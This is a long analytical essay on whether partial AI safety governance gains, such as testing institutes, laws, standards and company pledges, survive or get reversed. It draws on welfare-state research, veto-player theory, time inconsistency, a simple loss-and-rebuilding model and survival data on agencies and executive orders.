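# Whether partial AI safety gains last or can be reversed

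## What counts as a gain, and what counts as losing it

A partial gain in AI safety is a step that reduces the risk from advanced AI, or makes further reductions easier, without solving the problem. Examples include a government office that tests new models before release and a law that makes developers report serious accidents. Many people who work on AI risk expect safety to come, if it comes at all, from a long run of such steps. That plan works only if the early steps are still in place when later ones depend on them. For example, a testing office that opens in 2024 is little use in 2028 if a new government has closed it.

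*Have we already lost?* (2026), a blog post from inside the AI safety community, describes one version of the plan for AI safety as its author understood it in mid-2024. The first step was to gain time, mainly through voluntary promises by AI companies to hold back if their models became truly dangerous. Researchers would then build AI systems strong enough to speed up their own work but weak enough to control, and use them to find the technical and political solutions that nobody yet had. The author assumed that no one could halt AI development in the near term, so the plan depended heavily on companies keeping their promises even when doing so went against their interests. By early 2026 the author thought that many of the governance plans had failed. One commenter fairly objected that this had been the plan of a single circle of researchers, not of the whole field.

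But other strategies depend just as heavily on early steps. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay published by the research institute LawAI in April 2026, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well later (expert staff, reporting rules and powers to gather information). They say this capacity takes so long to build that a government that waits for unmistakable danger will probably be too late. It follows that a government that disbands this capacity can't quickly rebuild it. A forum discussion, *Best practices already exist*, adds that evaluations and incident reports produce the data that show whether things are on track. If incident reporting stops after two years, it is hard to see a trend in the data.

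Most of the AI cases fall between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Britain and the United States founded the first government testing institutes, and Anthropic published a policy that made its development of new models depend on how dangerous they were. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, and governments and companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and Canada's AI bill lapsed. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes a wider turn in which the American administration is shielding industry from hard regulation, the European Union is retreating, and global talks have stalled. California and New York still passed laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). Leicht recounts in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that Trump then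 signed an order aimed at overriding such state laws, after attempts to do so in Congress had failed. In 2026 the EU postponed part of its Act, Anthropic revised its policy, and Germany decided to found a testing institute.

### Five kinds of gain

*Institutions* are standing bodies with staff and a budget. A recent example is Germany's AI Security Institute, which the National Security Council approved on 8 June 2026. LawAI (2026) traces the decision to a commitment Germany made in Seoul two years earlier.

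*Technical standards* are written methods that many organisations can adopt. For example, in 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of an AI system.

*Norms* are shared expectations enforced by criticism rather than fines. One example is the expectation that a leading developer will publish its safety test results when it releases a frontier model.

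*Legal mandates* are duties that a government can enforce. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a policy covering which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

*Voluntary commitments* are promises that a company makes and can take back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy belongs here.

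A gain can move from one kind to another. Safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments, and SB 53 then made publishing one a legal duty. Gains of the same kind can also differ in how long they last. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance that starts from North Carolina, separates protections in executive policy, which officials can quickly create or revoke, from protections in statute, which are slow to enact but durable. Its conclusion that the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts is probably too strong, since the study also notes that some executive transparency rules outlived changes of administration and that the EU has deferred statutory duties on one class of high-risk AI systems to December 2027.

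### Five ways to lose one

The vocabulary for losses comes largely from research on welfare states. In the 1990s the political scientist Paul Pierson studied attempts by British and American conservatives to cut social programmes and found the basic structure mostly intact. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) agreed that most American programmes had survived, but argued that they protected people against a shrinking share of the risks they faced, because jobs and families had changed and the rules had not. He called this process drift. He also discussed conversion, a term he took from Kathleen Thelen, and layering, which he took from Eric Schickler. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, later sorted the types by whether people remove the old rules, neglect them, put them to new uses or add to them.

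For AI safety it helps to separate five ways of losing a gain.

**Repeal** is the formal cancellation of a rule, order, body or promise, such as the rescission of the 2023 order. It is the easiest kind of loss to notice and to put a date on.

**Postponement** means delaying the date on which a duty already adopted takes effect. Neither Hacker nor Mahoney and Thelen give it a category, but *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012), a paper on climate policy, shows why it deserves one. Governments readily accept commitments whose costs are years away, but often annul them just before they take effect, when the costs seem large again. There are also few people who would miss a duty that has never taken effect.

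**Hollowing out** means formally keeping a body or rule while cutting its staff, money, powers or publications. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) describes how this happens to international organisations. Member states stop paying their dues and send fewer and less senior delegates to meetings, until the organisation can no longer hire anyone or decide anything, but they rarely bother to dissolve it.

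**Conversion** means redirecting an existing body or rule to a different aim. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, give the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. Congress meant it for business trusts acting "in restraint of trade", but corporations persuaded federal courts that union organising counted as one too. The renaming of the American AI Safety Institute in 2025 raised the suspicion of conversion. But redirection can also strengthen a gain. Mahoney and Thelen cite the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress deliberately made weak in 1964. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law so broadly that it became the basis of one of the world's strongest affirmative action regimes.

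**Drift** is when a rule loses effect because it stays the same while the technology changes. Hacker and colleagues give the example of the American minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress acts. An AI counterpart is the compute threshold, which applies a rule only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10^26 operations. If developers learn to get the same dangerous capability from less computation, models with that capability can fall below the threshold. This is one reason Winter and Bullock want definitions that regulators can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Drift can also be deliberate, because opponents who can't repeal a rule may only have to block the update.

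Layering, the addition of new rules on top of old ones, is harder to classify because it can either strengthen a gain or weaken it. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) argues that as organisations add oversight structures for AI without redesigning who has authority over what, control disperses and supervision weakens. The paper presents this as an extension of institutional theory, and showing how common it is would take evidence from particular organisations.

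Hacker expected that drift, conversion and layering would make outright repeal easier later where they weaken a policy's supporters or its ability to do its job. An office that has lost its best staff and published nothing for a year has few defenders at the next budget. Counting only repeals would therefore miss much of the damage and record the rest later than it began.

### Form, function and effect

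Whether a gain has survived depends on the test used. The test of *form* is whether the body, rule or promise still exists, under its old name or a new one. The test of *function* is whether it still does what its creators meant it to do. The test of *effect* is whether it still changes what AI developers do.

Organisations often continue to exist while achieving little. Gray examined international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and counted one as alive if it held at least one internal meeting a year and made some progress towards its stated goals. About 52 per cent were alive, about 38 per cent were what she calls zombies, with open offices and some activity but few results, and about 10 per cent were essentially dead. Roughly nine in ten therefore still existed in some form, but only about half were functioning. There is no reason to expect the same percentages among AI bodies,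 most of which are only a few years old, but the gap is large enough that counting the AI bodies that exist could substantially overstate how many are working.

A body's name is not a reliable guide to whether its work has continued. Gray found that Central American governments ran their integration scheme under three successive names with little change in members or mandate. The Economic Community of West African States kept its name, but it achieved little on trade and became an effective peacekeeping body. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray suggests comparing a body's meetings and activities with its own past record. For an AI testing institute, that would mean comparing how many models its staff tested this year and last, how early they got access, and how much they published.

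Effect is the hardest test to apply, because it requires comparing what developers did with what they would have done anyway. A company may run a safety test that the law requires but that it would have run regardless, so full compliance can bring very little change. *Between Niti and Nyaya* describes an agency duty that took effect although no member of the public can enforce it, and points out that compliance with such a duty cannot show that the public gained a right.

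A hypothetical case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that in 2024 a minister founds a Model Testing Office by executive order. Its sixty staff test how much frontier models could help someone make biological weapons, and in the first year two developers delay a release to fix problems the staff found. The office passes all three tests. Here are five things that could happen to it by 2027.

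| What happens | Form | Function | Effect | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry cuts the staff to six, who keep up the website and test nothing | Survives | Lost | Lost | Hollowing out |
| A new minister renames the office and has the staff promote AI exports | Survives, renamed | Lost | Lost | Conversion |
| The staff run the same tests on chatbots every year, while the danger has moved to AI agents that the tests don't cover | Survives | Survives | Mostly lost | Drift |
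| The government abolishes the office, and developers go on using its tests before each release | Lost | Lost | Survives for now | Repeal |
| Parliament abolishes the office and gives its staff and tasks to a regulator | Lost | Survives | Survives | Repeal in name only |

The two abolitions would make headlines even though developers behave much as before in both, while the other three would pass almost unnoticed. An effect may plausibly outlive its source. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in later models. But when an office has gone and only the habit remains, developers can drop the habit whenever it becomes inconvenient, and it is no longer anyone's job to notice.

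### Three claims about ratchets

A ratchet is a process in which steps forward are much easier to take than to undo. People who describe a safety gain as a ratchet may be claiming that it is irreversible, that it is hard to reverse, or that it makes the next gain more likely. Each claim requires different evidence.

A single reversal refutes a claim of irreversibility, and few political achievements could meet that standard. Mahoney and Thelen argue that institutions are neither automatic nor self-perpetuating. Those who benefit from an institution have to keep mobilising support for it, and research on path dependence (the way past choices narrow later ones) suggests that true lock-in is rare. Most strategies also don't require irreversibility. The promises in the 2024 plan only had to hold through a few dangerous years.

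Some gains are harder to reverse than others, depending on who would lose from the reversal. Levin and colleagues give the example of the American health reforms, which let young adults stay on their parents' insurance until the age of 26. This immediately gave a group of families a reason to defend the provision. The best evidence that a gain is hard to reverse is a serious attempt that failed, or that succeeded with visible difficulty. A rule that nobody has yet tried to undo may be hard to reverse, or may have lasted only because it hasn't been challenged.

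American cybersecurity offers a hopeful precedent for the claim that one gain makes the next more likely. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a 2013 executive order directed NIST to write a cybersecurity framework, which was published in 2014 as voluntary guidance. Later that year Congress passed the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which put NIST's role into statute but kept the standards voluntary. Within two years, an order that any later president could have cancelled was followed by a law. This doesn't prove that the order caused the law, since data breaches were increasing pressure on Congress anyway.

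A gain can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. A weak statute may be very hard to repeal and still make a stronger one less likely, if legislators decide that they have dealt with the matter. An executive order may last only fifteen months, but people trained under it may go on to write a statute. Levin and colleagues base their advice on this difference. They ask what would make a policy immediately hard to reverse, what would entrench support for it over time, and what would expand the population that supports it. They consider immediate difficulty of reversal useful because it gives support time to develop, but not essential if support starts to grow quickly. They do consider it essential that support grows over time and spreads to more people. In their view, a policy that starts out fragile can still last, while a large reform that looks like a transformation can disappear after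 the next election.

Levin and colleagues note that American advocates of universal health care lost in 1993, regrouped, and got a different result under President Obama. They doubt that climate policy allows such second attempts, because the damage accumulates while the losing side regroups. If advanced AI is only a few years away, a safety gain that one government drops and another restores a decade later may also come back too late to help.

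## Theories of why gains hold or slip

Whether a safety gain is in place when people need it depends on how often such gains disappear and how quickly people rebuild them. Most of the relevant theory is about how gains disappear. Historians, political scientists and economists have tried to explain why some public commitments outlast the people who made them while others end at the first change of government. Few of them had AI in mind, but their explanations lead to fairly definite predictions about it, some of which conflict.

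### Crises that leave something behind

The economic historian Robert Higgs described the best-known political ratchet in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. As the economics website Econlib summarises his argument, the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly through the two world wars and the Great Depression. In each crisis it raised taxes, spent more and took on new regulatory powers. Afterwards it gave up much of this, but never all of it.

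Higgs noted that government was already growing before each crisis, so a larger government afterwards shows a lasting effect only if it exceeds the earlier trend. He thought the usual explanation for why such growth lasts, that new agencies acquire staff and clients who defend them, was true but incomplete. He put more weight on beliefs. People who had lived through wartime controls saw that many of the disasters opponents had predicted did not happen, and they came to tolerate powers they would once have refused.

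If this is right, a serious AI accident could do more for oversight than years of advocacy, and some of the emergency powers would remain after the alarm had passed. But the gains of 2023 and 2024 mostly followed warnings rather than a disaster, so there is less reason to expect this ratchet to preserve them. The ratchet can also preserve the wrong powers, since a government that responded to an AI emergency by taking over data centres to speed up military development might keep those powers too.

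There is some disagreement about whether a crisis is a good start for a reform. Econlib counts the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform that followed the 2008 crash, as a recent example of the ratchet effect. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), thought that the act's origin in a crisis would make it easier to attack, because opponents could argue in better times that the country no longer needed it. They point to the Civilian Conservation Corps, a Depression programme that gave work to unemployed young men. Politicians treated it as temporary, gave it no solid institutional home, and dropped it when the Second World War took its recruits. A reform's survival may depend on whether people use the crisis to build a permanent organisation.

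### Increasing returns

Some commitments become harder to abandon even without a crisis. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) applied the idea of increasing returns to institutions. Economists had developed it to explain why one technology can shut out its rivals. Under increasing returns, each step makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. The economist Brian Arthur had named four conditions that produce this effect, and all of them could apply to an AI testing institute.

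Four things can help an AI safety institute last. It has a large set-up cost, because it must hire specialists, build secure computers and negotiate access to unreleased models, and closing it would not recover the money. Its staff learn to test better with each model. Coordination also helps, because a test becomes more useful to each developer as other developers and foreign institutes adopt it. Finally, developers who expect the institute to last will plan their releases around it, which gives them a reason to want it to last. Arthur called this effect adaptive expectations.

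Pierson argued that these effects are often stronger in politics than in markets. A badly run agency rarely has a competitor that can drive it out of business, and it is hard to tell which policy caused which result. Switching also causes problems for politicians now, while the benefits arrive after the next election. Pierson quotes Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 refused to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. This focus on the short term protects an existing safety body, but it would also have made the body harder to found.

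This kind of persistence is far from permanence. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that at some point had enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least fifty years. This is striking continuity, as Pierson says, but the other 21 did not stay above the mark that long.

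Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, applied this line of thought to AI, arguing that new AI institutions are difficult to change once governments have set them up, so early choices about their purpose, membership and staffing will either constrain or speed up whatever governments try later. Stix based this on general research about institutions, since there were few specialist AI bodies to study. A testing institute that nobody can redirect is safe from conversion, but it may also keep running the same tests after the main dangers have changed.

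Pierson's argument also implies that new gains are easier to reverse, because returns take time to build up. He notes that the British government could impose the metric system because the cost of switching was fairly low. A young AI office with a small staff is similarly easy to redirect, and the American AI Safety Institute was renamed within two years of its founding. Shared technical standards may last longer. Jedlička cites American railways, which had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War. The Union's victory helped one gauge become the common standard.

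### Supporters and opponents

Policy feedback is the way a policy, once in force, creates supporters or opponents who affect whether it survives. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is a standard example of successful feedback. Congress passed it in 1965, it was running within a year, and its recipients soon felt entitled to it. Patashnik and Zelizer complain that researchers had mostly studied successes like this and so knew little about when feedback fails.

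A reform is at risk when it takes something from a well-organised group to give everybody a small benefit, because the public loses interest while the group prepares to challenge the reform again. AI safety rules fit this pattern well, since a rule that prevents an accident gives everyone some safety that nobody can see, while its costs fall on a handful of companies.

A reform is also harder to sustain when its benefits arrive late. The original Social Security law of 1935 started collecting payroll tax in 1937 but would not have paid monthly pensions until 1942. Congress had to bring the date forward to 1940 and make the payments more generous. Spreading resources thinly can be just as damaging. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant for about a dozen distressed cities, but by the time it passed, 227 congressional districts qualified for the same money. No group cared enough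 to defend the programme, and it was merged into another funding stream a few years later.

Some reforms with diffuse benefits do last. Patashnik and Zelizer give airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act as examples. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, concludes from Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* that reforms last best if they change institutions or the way governments make policy. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also abolished the board that had protected them from competition. The tax reform of 1986 removed many loopholes but did not change how Congress writes tax bills, and the loopholes came back. A reform can also last if some people's income depends on it, because they then have a reason to defend it. For AI, these people might be auditors, testing firms and security companies.

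Opponents can organise too, and they often have more to spend. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that the main lesson of his book is that the political battle doesn't end when a law passes. In 1988 Congress extended Medicare to cover prescription drugs and charged richer pensioners up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would pay the full amount. Support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

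An AI law would be most vulnerable in the same period, after its burdens have become clear and before anyone can show a benefit. Jedlička expects opposition to grow as AI spreads, because workers, suppliers and investors who depend on the industry could form a bloc he calls "AI-loyalists". He thinks people who lose jobs or autonomy could form an opposing bloc. That bloc might defend safety rules, though it could easily care more about jobs than about catastrophic risk.

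The margin of the original vote also matters. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research by Maltzman and Shipan, who found that later Congresses are more likely to amend a law that faced more opposition when it passed. Some of those amendments are friendly. But after a narrow party-line vote, companies can see that the rule may not last, so they have less reason to invest in complying with it.

### How many people must agree

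In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) analyzes stability by counting veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. An ordinary American law needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto.

If possible policies are points on a map, each player has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. The policies a player prefers to the current one lie inside a circle centred on its favourite point, with the current policy on the edge. Each player will accept only a move into its own circle, so change is possible only where all the circles overlap. Adding a player can shrink this overlap but never enlarge it. Moving the players further apart also shrinks it.

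Counting institutions can be misleading, however. A veto player whose preferred policy lies between those of the others adds no protection, because any change the others all accept will suit that player too. Tsebelis says that if American parties were perfectly disciplined and one party held the House, the Senate and the presidency, there would be only one veto player. The closer the parties come to that, the more an AI statute's survival depends on a single election. The EU's postponement of part of its AI Act shows that even a system with many veto players will undo a commitment once enough of them want to.

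Opponents can also look for a procedure that fewer players can block. When François Mitterrand was president of France and his opponents controlled parliament, they tried to legislate by ordinance, which needed his signature. He refused to sign, so they passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Similarly, President Trump issued an order against state AI laws after attempts in Congress had failed.

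An executive order is the easiest gain to reverse, because a president can cancel it with one signature. A company pledge is similar if the company's leaders can rewrite it by themselves. New leaders may even benefit from reversing a gain. Alexander Hamilton warned in the *Federalist Papers* that a successor often treats undoing a predecessor's work as the best proof of his own ability. Being easy to reverse also weakens a gain while it is still in force. If developers expect the next president to cancel a testing rule, they won't build teams to comply with it, and few people will then mind when the rule is cancelled.

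Veto players protect bad rules as well as good ones. The same three American veto players must agree before Congress can update a compute threshold that technology has made outdated, so a statute that is safe from repeal may be especially prone to drift.

### Governments that expect to lose

Politicians who know that rivals may soon replace them have a reason to make their work hard to undo. The political scientist Terry Moe argued that they therefore insulate the agencies they create by writing detailed mandates, relying on professional staff who will defend their own independence, limiting political oversight and giving the courts a larger role. In a passage that Pierson quotes, Moe says that these politicians create structures "that even they cannot control".

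Moe thought these structures often made agencies less effective, which could be a serious problem for AI. A mandate detailed enough to bind a hostile successor may also stop a friendly one from responding to new models. Peterson (2026) warns in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that when governments use AI in their own administration, later officials can learn from standardised checks how to abuse power without triggering them.

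de Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, pointed out that Moe had treated political uncertainty as a constant, when some parties face much more of it than others. He modelled two groups that compete for power over and over again. Whoever wins can dismantle the other's programmes or leave them alone. If both groups expect to spend time out of office, each has a reason to hold back, because the other will have its chance to retaliate. So uncertainty can make cooperation easier, which is the opposite of what the earlier, informal accounts suggested. When one group nearly always wins, only the weaker group insulates its programmes, during its rare periods in power.

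Some evidence suggests that politicians think ahead in this way. *Competing for transparency* (2015) examined when Mexico's 31 states and Federal District passed laws giving the public access to government information. States with closer political competition passed them sooner, even after allowing for corruption, civil society and the party in power. The pattern best fitted an insurance motive, in which a governing party that might lose wants to be able to watch its successors.

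For AI, this suggests that the most durable designs will come from governments worried about the next election. A government that expects to win will probably leave safety to officials' discretion. De Figueiredo's peaceful outcome also requires both sides to have something to lose. If only one party has built AI safety programmes, the other has no reason to fear retaliation in kind. Statutes also protect programmes less well in a parliamentary system like Britain's, where a new majority can usually repeal what the old one passed.

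### Promises that become too expensive

Some commitments fail even though the person who made them was sincere and stays in charge. This can happen because the best plan today may include an action that is no longer the best choice when the time comes to take it. Economists call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained it in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, work that the Nobel Prize committee (2004) later honoured.

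The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* uses flood relief, a standard illustration. A government wants people not to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood damage. If people believe this, they build elsewhere and the policy costs nothing. But once houses on the plain are flooded, refusing to help looks cruel, and the government pays. People can foresee this, so they build. The government's aims stay the same throughout, but its best action changes once people have built.

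A company that promises to pause development if its models become too dangerous is in a similar position. It gets some of the benefits of the promise, such as public trust, easier recruitment and perhaps lighter regulation, before it would have to pause. It also makes the promise before it knows what its rivals will do.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose the company would lose 5 units from reduced trust if it broke the promise. If it paused, it would lose 2 if its rivals paused too, and 10 if they carried on. If the company thinks there is a 75% chance that its rivals would pause, its expected loss from keeping the promise is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4. That is less than 5, so the company can promise in good faith. But its actual loss from pausing will be either 2 or 10. If its rivals carry on, it would lose 10 by pausing and only 5 by breaking the promise, so it breaks the promise.

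Rivals can do the same calculation. If each company starts to doubt the others and the 75% falls to 50%, the expected loss from keeping the promise rises to 6, and the company shouldn't make the promise. Anthropic has since revised its original policy, which was roughly this kind of promise.

A government could make such a promise credible by fining companies that break it, which raises the cost of breaking it above 10, or by requiring all the companies to pause together, which lowers the cost of pausing to 2. A company could instead promise to pause only if its rivals do. It would be more likely to keep that promise, but a single rival that refused could release all the others from theirs. In each case, outsiders must be able to see whether the company has kept its promise. Pierson notes that research on credible commitments has mostly studied matters like budget deficits, which are easy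 to monitor. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

### A small model of loss and rebuilding

These mechanisms affect how often gains disappear and how quickly they return. A simple model shows how the two rates combine. Suppose that a gain in place has a probability *h* of disappearing each year, and a missing gain has a probability *r* of coming back. In the long run losses and returns must balance, so if *p* is the chance that the gain is in place, then *p* × *h* = (1 − *p*) × *r*. This gives:

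*p* = *r* / (*r* + *h*)

If *r* = 0.5, a missing gain takes two years on average to return. With *h* = 0.25, the gain then lasts four years on average and is in place 67% of the time, while with *h* = 0.05 it lasts twenty years and is in place 91% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured either rate for AI safety.

The difference grows when a plan needs several gains at once. If it needs four, and each comes and goes independently, the chance that all four are in place is about 20% in the fragile case (0.67 to the fourth power) and 68% in the durable case. If the plan needs all four to last through five dangerous years without a break, the chance is about 36% with *h* = 0.05 and 0.3% with *h* = 0.25, even if all four are in place at the start.

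Independence is a generous assumption in one respect and a harsh one in another. Suppose instead that all four gains depend on the same government, so that one election removes them together and another restores them together. With the same values of *h* and *r*, the results are:

| | All four in place | None in place |
|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.25, independent | 20% | 1% |
| *h* = 0.25, shared fate | 67% | 33% |
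| *h* = 0.05, independent | 68% | Under 0.01% |
| *h* = 0.05, shared fate | 91% | 9% |

If the four gains last or fail together, a plan that needs all of them benefits, because they are more often present at the same time. But this greatly hurts a plan that treats them as backups for one another and needs only one to survive. With *h* = 0.25, the chance of having no protection rises from about 1% to 33%.

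An election usually adds to the ordinary risks instead of replacing them. If the durable case also includes a one-in-eight chance each year that a new government removes all four gains (roughly an election every four years with even odds of a hostile winner), and people must then rebuild each gain separately, the long-run chance of having all four falls from 68% to about 46%. The chance that all four are back is only 28% two years after such a removal, and 58% after four years, when the next election is due.

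The rebuilding rate *r* also affects the value of an early victory, which matters most when a second chance is unlikely. *How long do policy changes matter*, a forum post by an economist, observes that a policy's lasting effect depends both on whether someone repeals it and on whether it would have passed anyway. In the model, the advantage of starting with a gain is multiplied each year by 1 − *h* − *r*. With *h* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.5, only about 9% of the advantage is left after three years, because the gain would probably have arrived by then anyway. If *r* is only 0.1, about 61% is left.

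The model keeps *h* constant, although increasing returns should make a gain safer as it ages. It also ignores the possibility that one gain makes another easier to win. Patashnik and Zelizer cite a termination rate of about 1% a year for young American spending programmes, far below either value of *h* used here, but those programmes send money to people who would feel its loss.

### Do only painless gains last?

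The AI safety gains that last may be the ones that demand nothing of anyone, which is a serious objection to treating durability as good news. Companies don't pay lobbyists to remove a duty they barely notice, veto players have little reason to fight over it, and a promise that requires no sacrifice is easy to keep. If so, most surviving safety measures would be ones that never changed what developers did.

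Patashnik and Zelizer describe laws like this. Legislators often pass symbolic measures to show support for a popular cause without facing the burdens of real change. In the model, *h* might be 0.05 for measures that do nothing and 0.25 for those that bind. An average across both would look reassuring, but a plan that needed four binding measures would have only a 20% chance of having them all.

The objection is probably too strong as a general rule. The Clean Air Act imposed costs on industry and airline deregulation exposed protected companies to competition, yet both lasted. Complying with a rule can also become cheaper after the initial investment. A company that has spent two years building a testing team may need to spend almost nothing more to obey a testing rule, and an observer who measured the cost at that point would wrongly conclude that the rule had always cost little. Some cheap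 measures, such as incident reporting, are also useful.

A fair test would compare measures of the same legal form adopted at about the same time, since statutes may both cost more and be harder to repeal than pledges. Researchers would estimate each measure's cost at adoption from compliance budgets, delayed releases and the money opponents spent fighting it. Years later, they would check whether the measure still worked and whether developers behaved differently because of it. If the objection is right, survival rates should fall steeply as initial cost rises, and the surviving measures should have changed very little.

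The most informative cases would be burdensome measures that survived a determined attempt at repeal. Researchers would also need to check what the surviving measures still require, because legislators may keep a law but remove its one burdensome clause. Pledges offer another test, since a pledge can become harder to keep while its wording stays the same. If companies tend to rewrite their pledges shortly before those pledges would force them to stop, that would be strong evidence for the objection.

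## How long laws, agencies, orders and pledges last in other fields

Nobody has yet measured how likely an AI safety gain is to disappear in a given year (*h* in the model above). But researchers have measured similar rates for American agencies and international organisations, and have followed presidential orders, laws and corporate climate targets over many years. The yearly rates range from well under 1% to about 4%, partly because researchers define loss differently.

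### The hazard rate

Governments founded 561 international organisations between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them had ended, at an average age of 23 years. This average doesn't show how long international organisations last in general, because it leaves out the 343 that still existed, some of which were more than a century old.

Survival analysis avoids this mistake. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live with an illness or after an operation. It counts every patient or agency for as long as researchers can observe it, including those still surviving when the data end. The main quantity is the hazard rate, the probability that something ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If an agency's hazard rate is 5% every year, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

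To find out what raises the hazard, researchers often use the Cox model:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline hazard at age *t*, each *x* is a circumstance such as a hostile president, and each *b* measures how much that circumstance raises or lowers the hazard. A *b* of 0.52 multiplies the hazard by exp(0.52), or about 1.7. The baseline can take any shape, so researchers don't have to assume that old agencies are safer than young ones.

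### Agencies

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman published the best-known evidence that government agencies almost never disappear. About 15% of the American federal agencies that existed in 1923 were gone by 1973, or roughly 0.3% a year.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that Kaufman's method favoured durable agencies. Kaufman compared two dates, so he missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. He also looked only at executive departments, where agencies may be safer than independent ones. Lewis used the government's official manual to list 426 agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997, and followed each of them year by year. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) had closed. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%, but Lewis's own article gives 62%. The 251 closures occurred over 6,550 years of agency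 life, an average hazard of about 3.8% a year, which is more than ten times Kaufman's. At that rate, half of all new agencies would be gone after about 18 years.

Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it closed and all its functions ended, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Renaming an agency or moving all of it to another department didn't count. Many of the 251 terminations therefore ended an organisation but not its work. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it set up the Surface Transportation Board to do its remaining work. Lewis thinks such changes still matter, because an agency's location and number of political appointees affect the policies it carries out.

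Lewis's estimates show how strongly politics affects the risk:

| Circumstance | Hazard compared with other agencies |
|---|---|
| The president's party differs from that of the president at the agency's founding | 1.7 times |
| One party controls both Congress and the presidency | About 2 times |
| The country is at war | About 2.6 times |
| The founders meant the agency to be temporary | About 3.7 times |
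| The agency rests on a statute rather than executive action | About half |
| The agency has its own line in the budget | No clear difference |

The result for statutes supports the usual advice to give a safety body a legal basis. But some of the difference may come from political support rather than legal form, since Congress is more likely to create an agency by statute if many members already want it.

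The risk of termination was highest when an agency founded under one party's full control came under the full control of the other. Lewis adds the separate effects and reports a 236% increase in the hazard, but effects multiply in a Cox model, so the same coefficients imply a hazard nearly five times the baseline. Such agencies were about 20% less likely to survive for ten years.

This is a problem for the theory that politicians can protect an agency by insulating it. As Lewis points out, an agency's design is of little use if the next government can simply abolish the agency. In a later article, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) examined whether insulated agencies last longer. If they do, presidents have a growing problem, because the agencies they can't direct will tend to outlast the ones they can.

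In Britain, good performance doesn't seem to have protected agencies much either. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than agencies that met them, and the replacements performed no better. Financially independent agencies were somewhat less likely to close. If AI bodies are similar, testing models well won't do much to protect an institute after the politician who founded it leaves office.

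### Executive orders

Most American executive orders outlast the administration that issued them, even though a president can cancel one with a signature. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied survival analysis to orders from 1937 to 2013. She expected orders from periods of divided government to last longer, because a president who faces a hostile Congress tends to issue more moderate ones. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, repeated her analysis and extended it to 2021. They found that presidents had never revoked about 75% of all orders.

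But a revocation isn't always a loss. In 1986 President Reagan issued one order that revoked more than 360 others, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. These made up about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data, and leaving out Reagan's order weakens Thrower's main results.

New presidents cancel some orders that still matter, but only a few at a time. In their first years, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's. Each of their predecessors had signed more than 250. The revoked orders probably include many of those the two parties cared about most. American policy on foreign aid and abortion is an extreme case. Reagan barred aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions, Clinton lifted the ban, Bush restored it, Obama lifted it, Trump expanded it and Biden lifted it again. The 75% is therefore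 a poor guide to whether an AI order will last if the other party has promised to cancel it.

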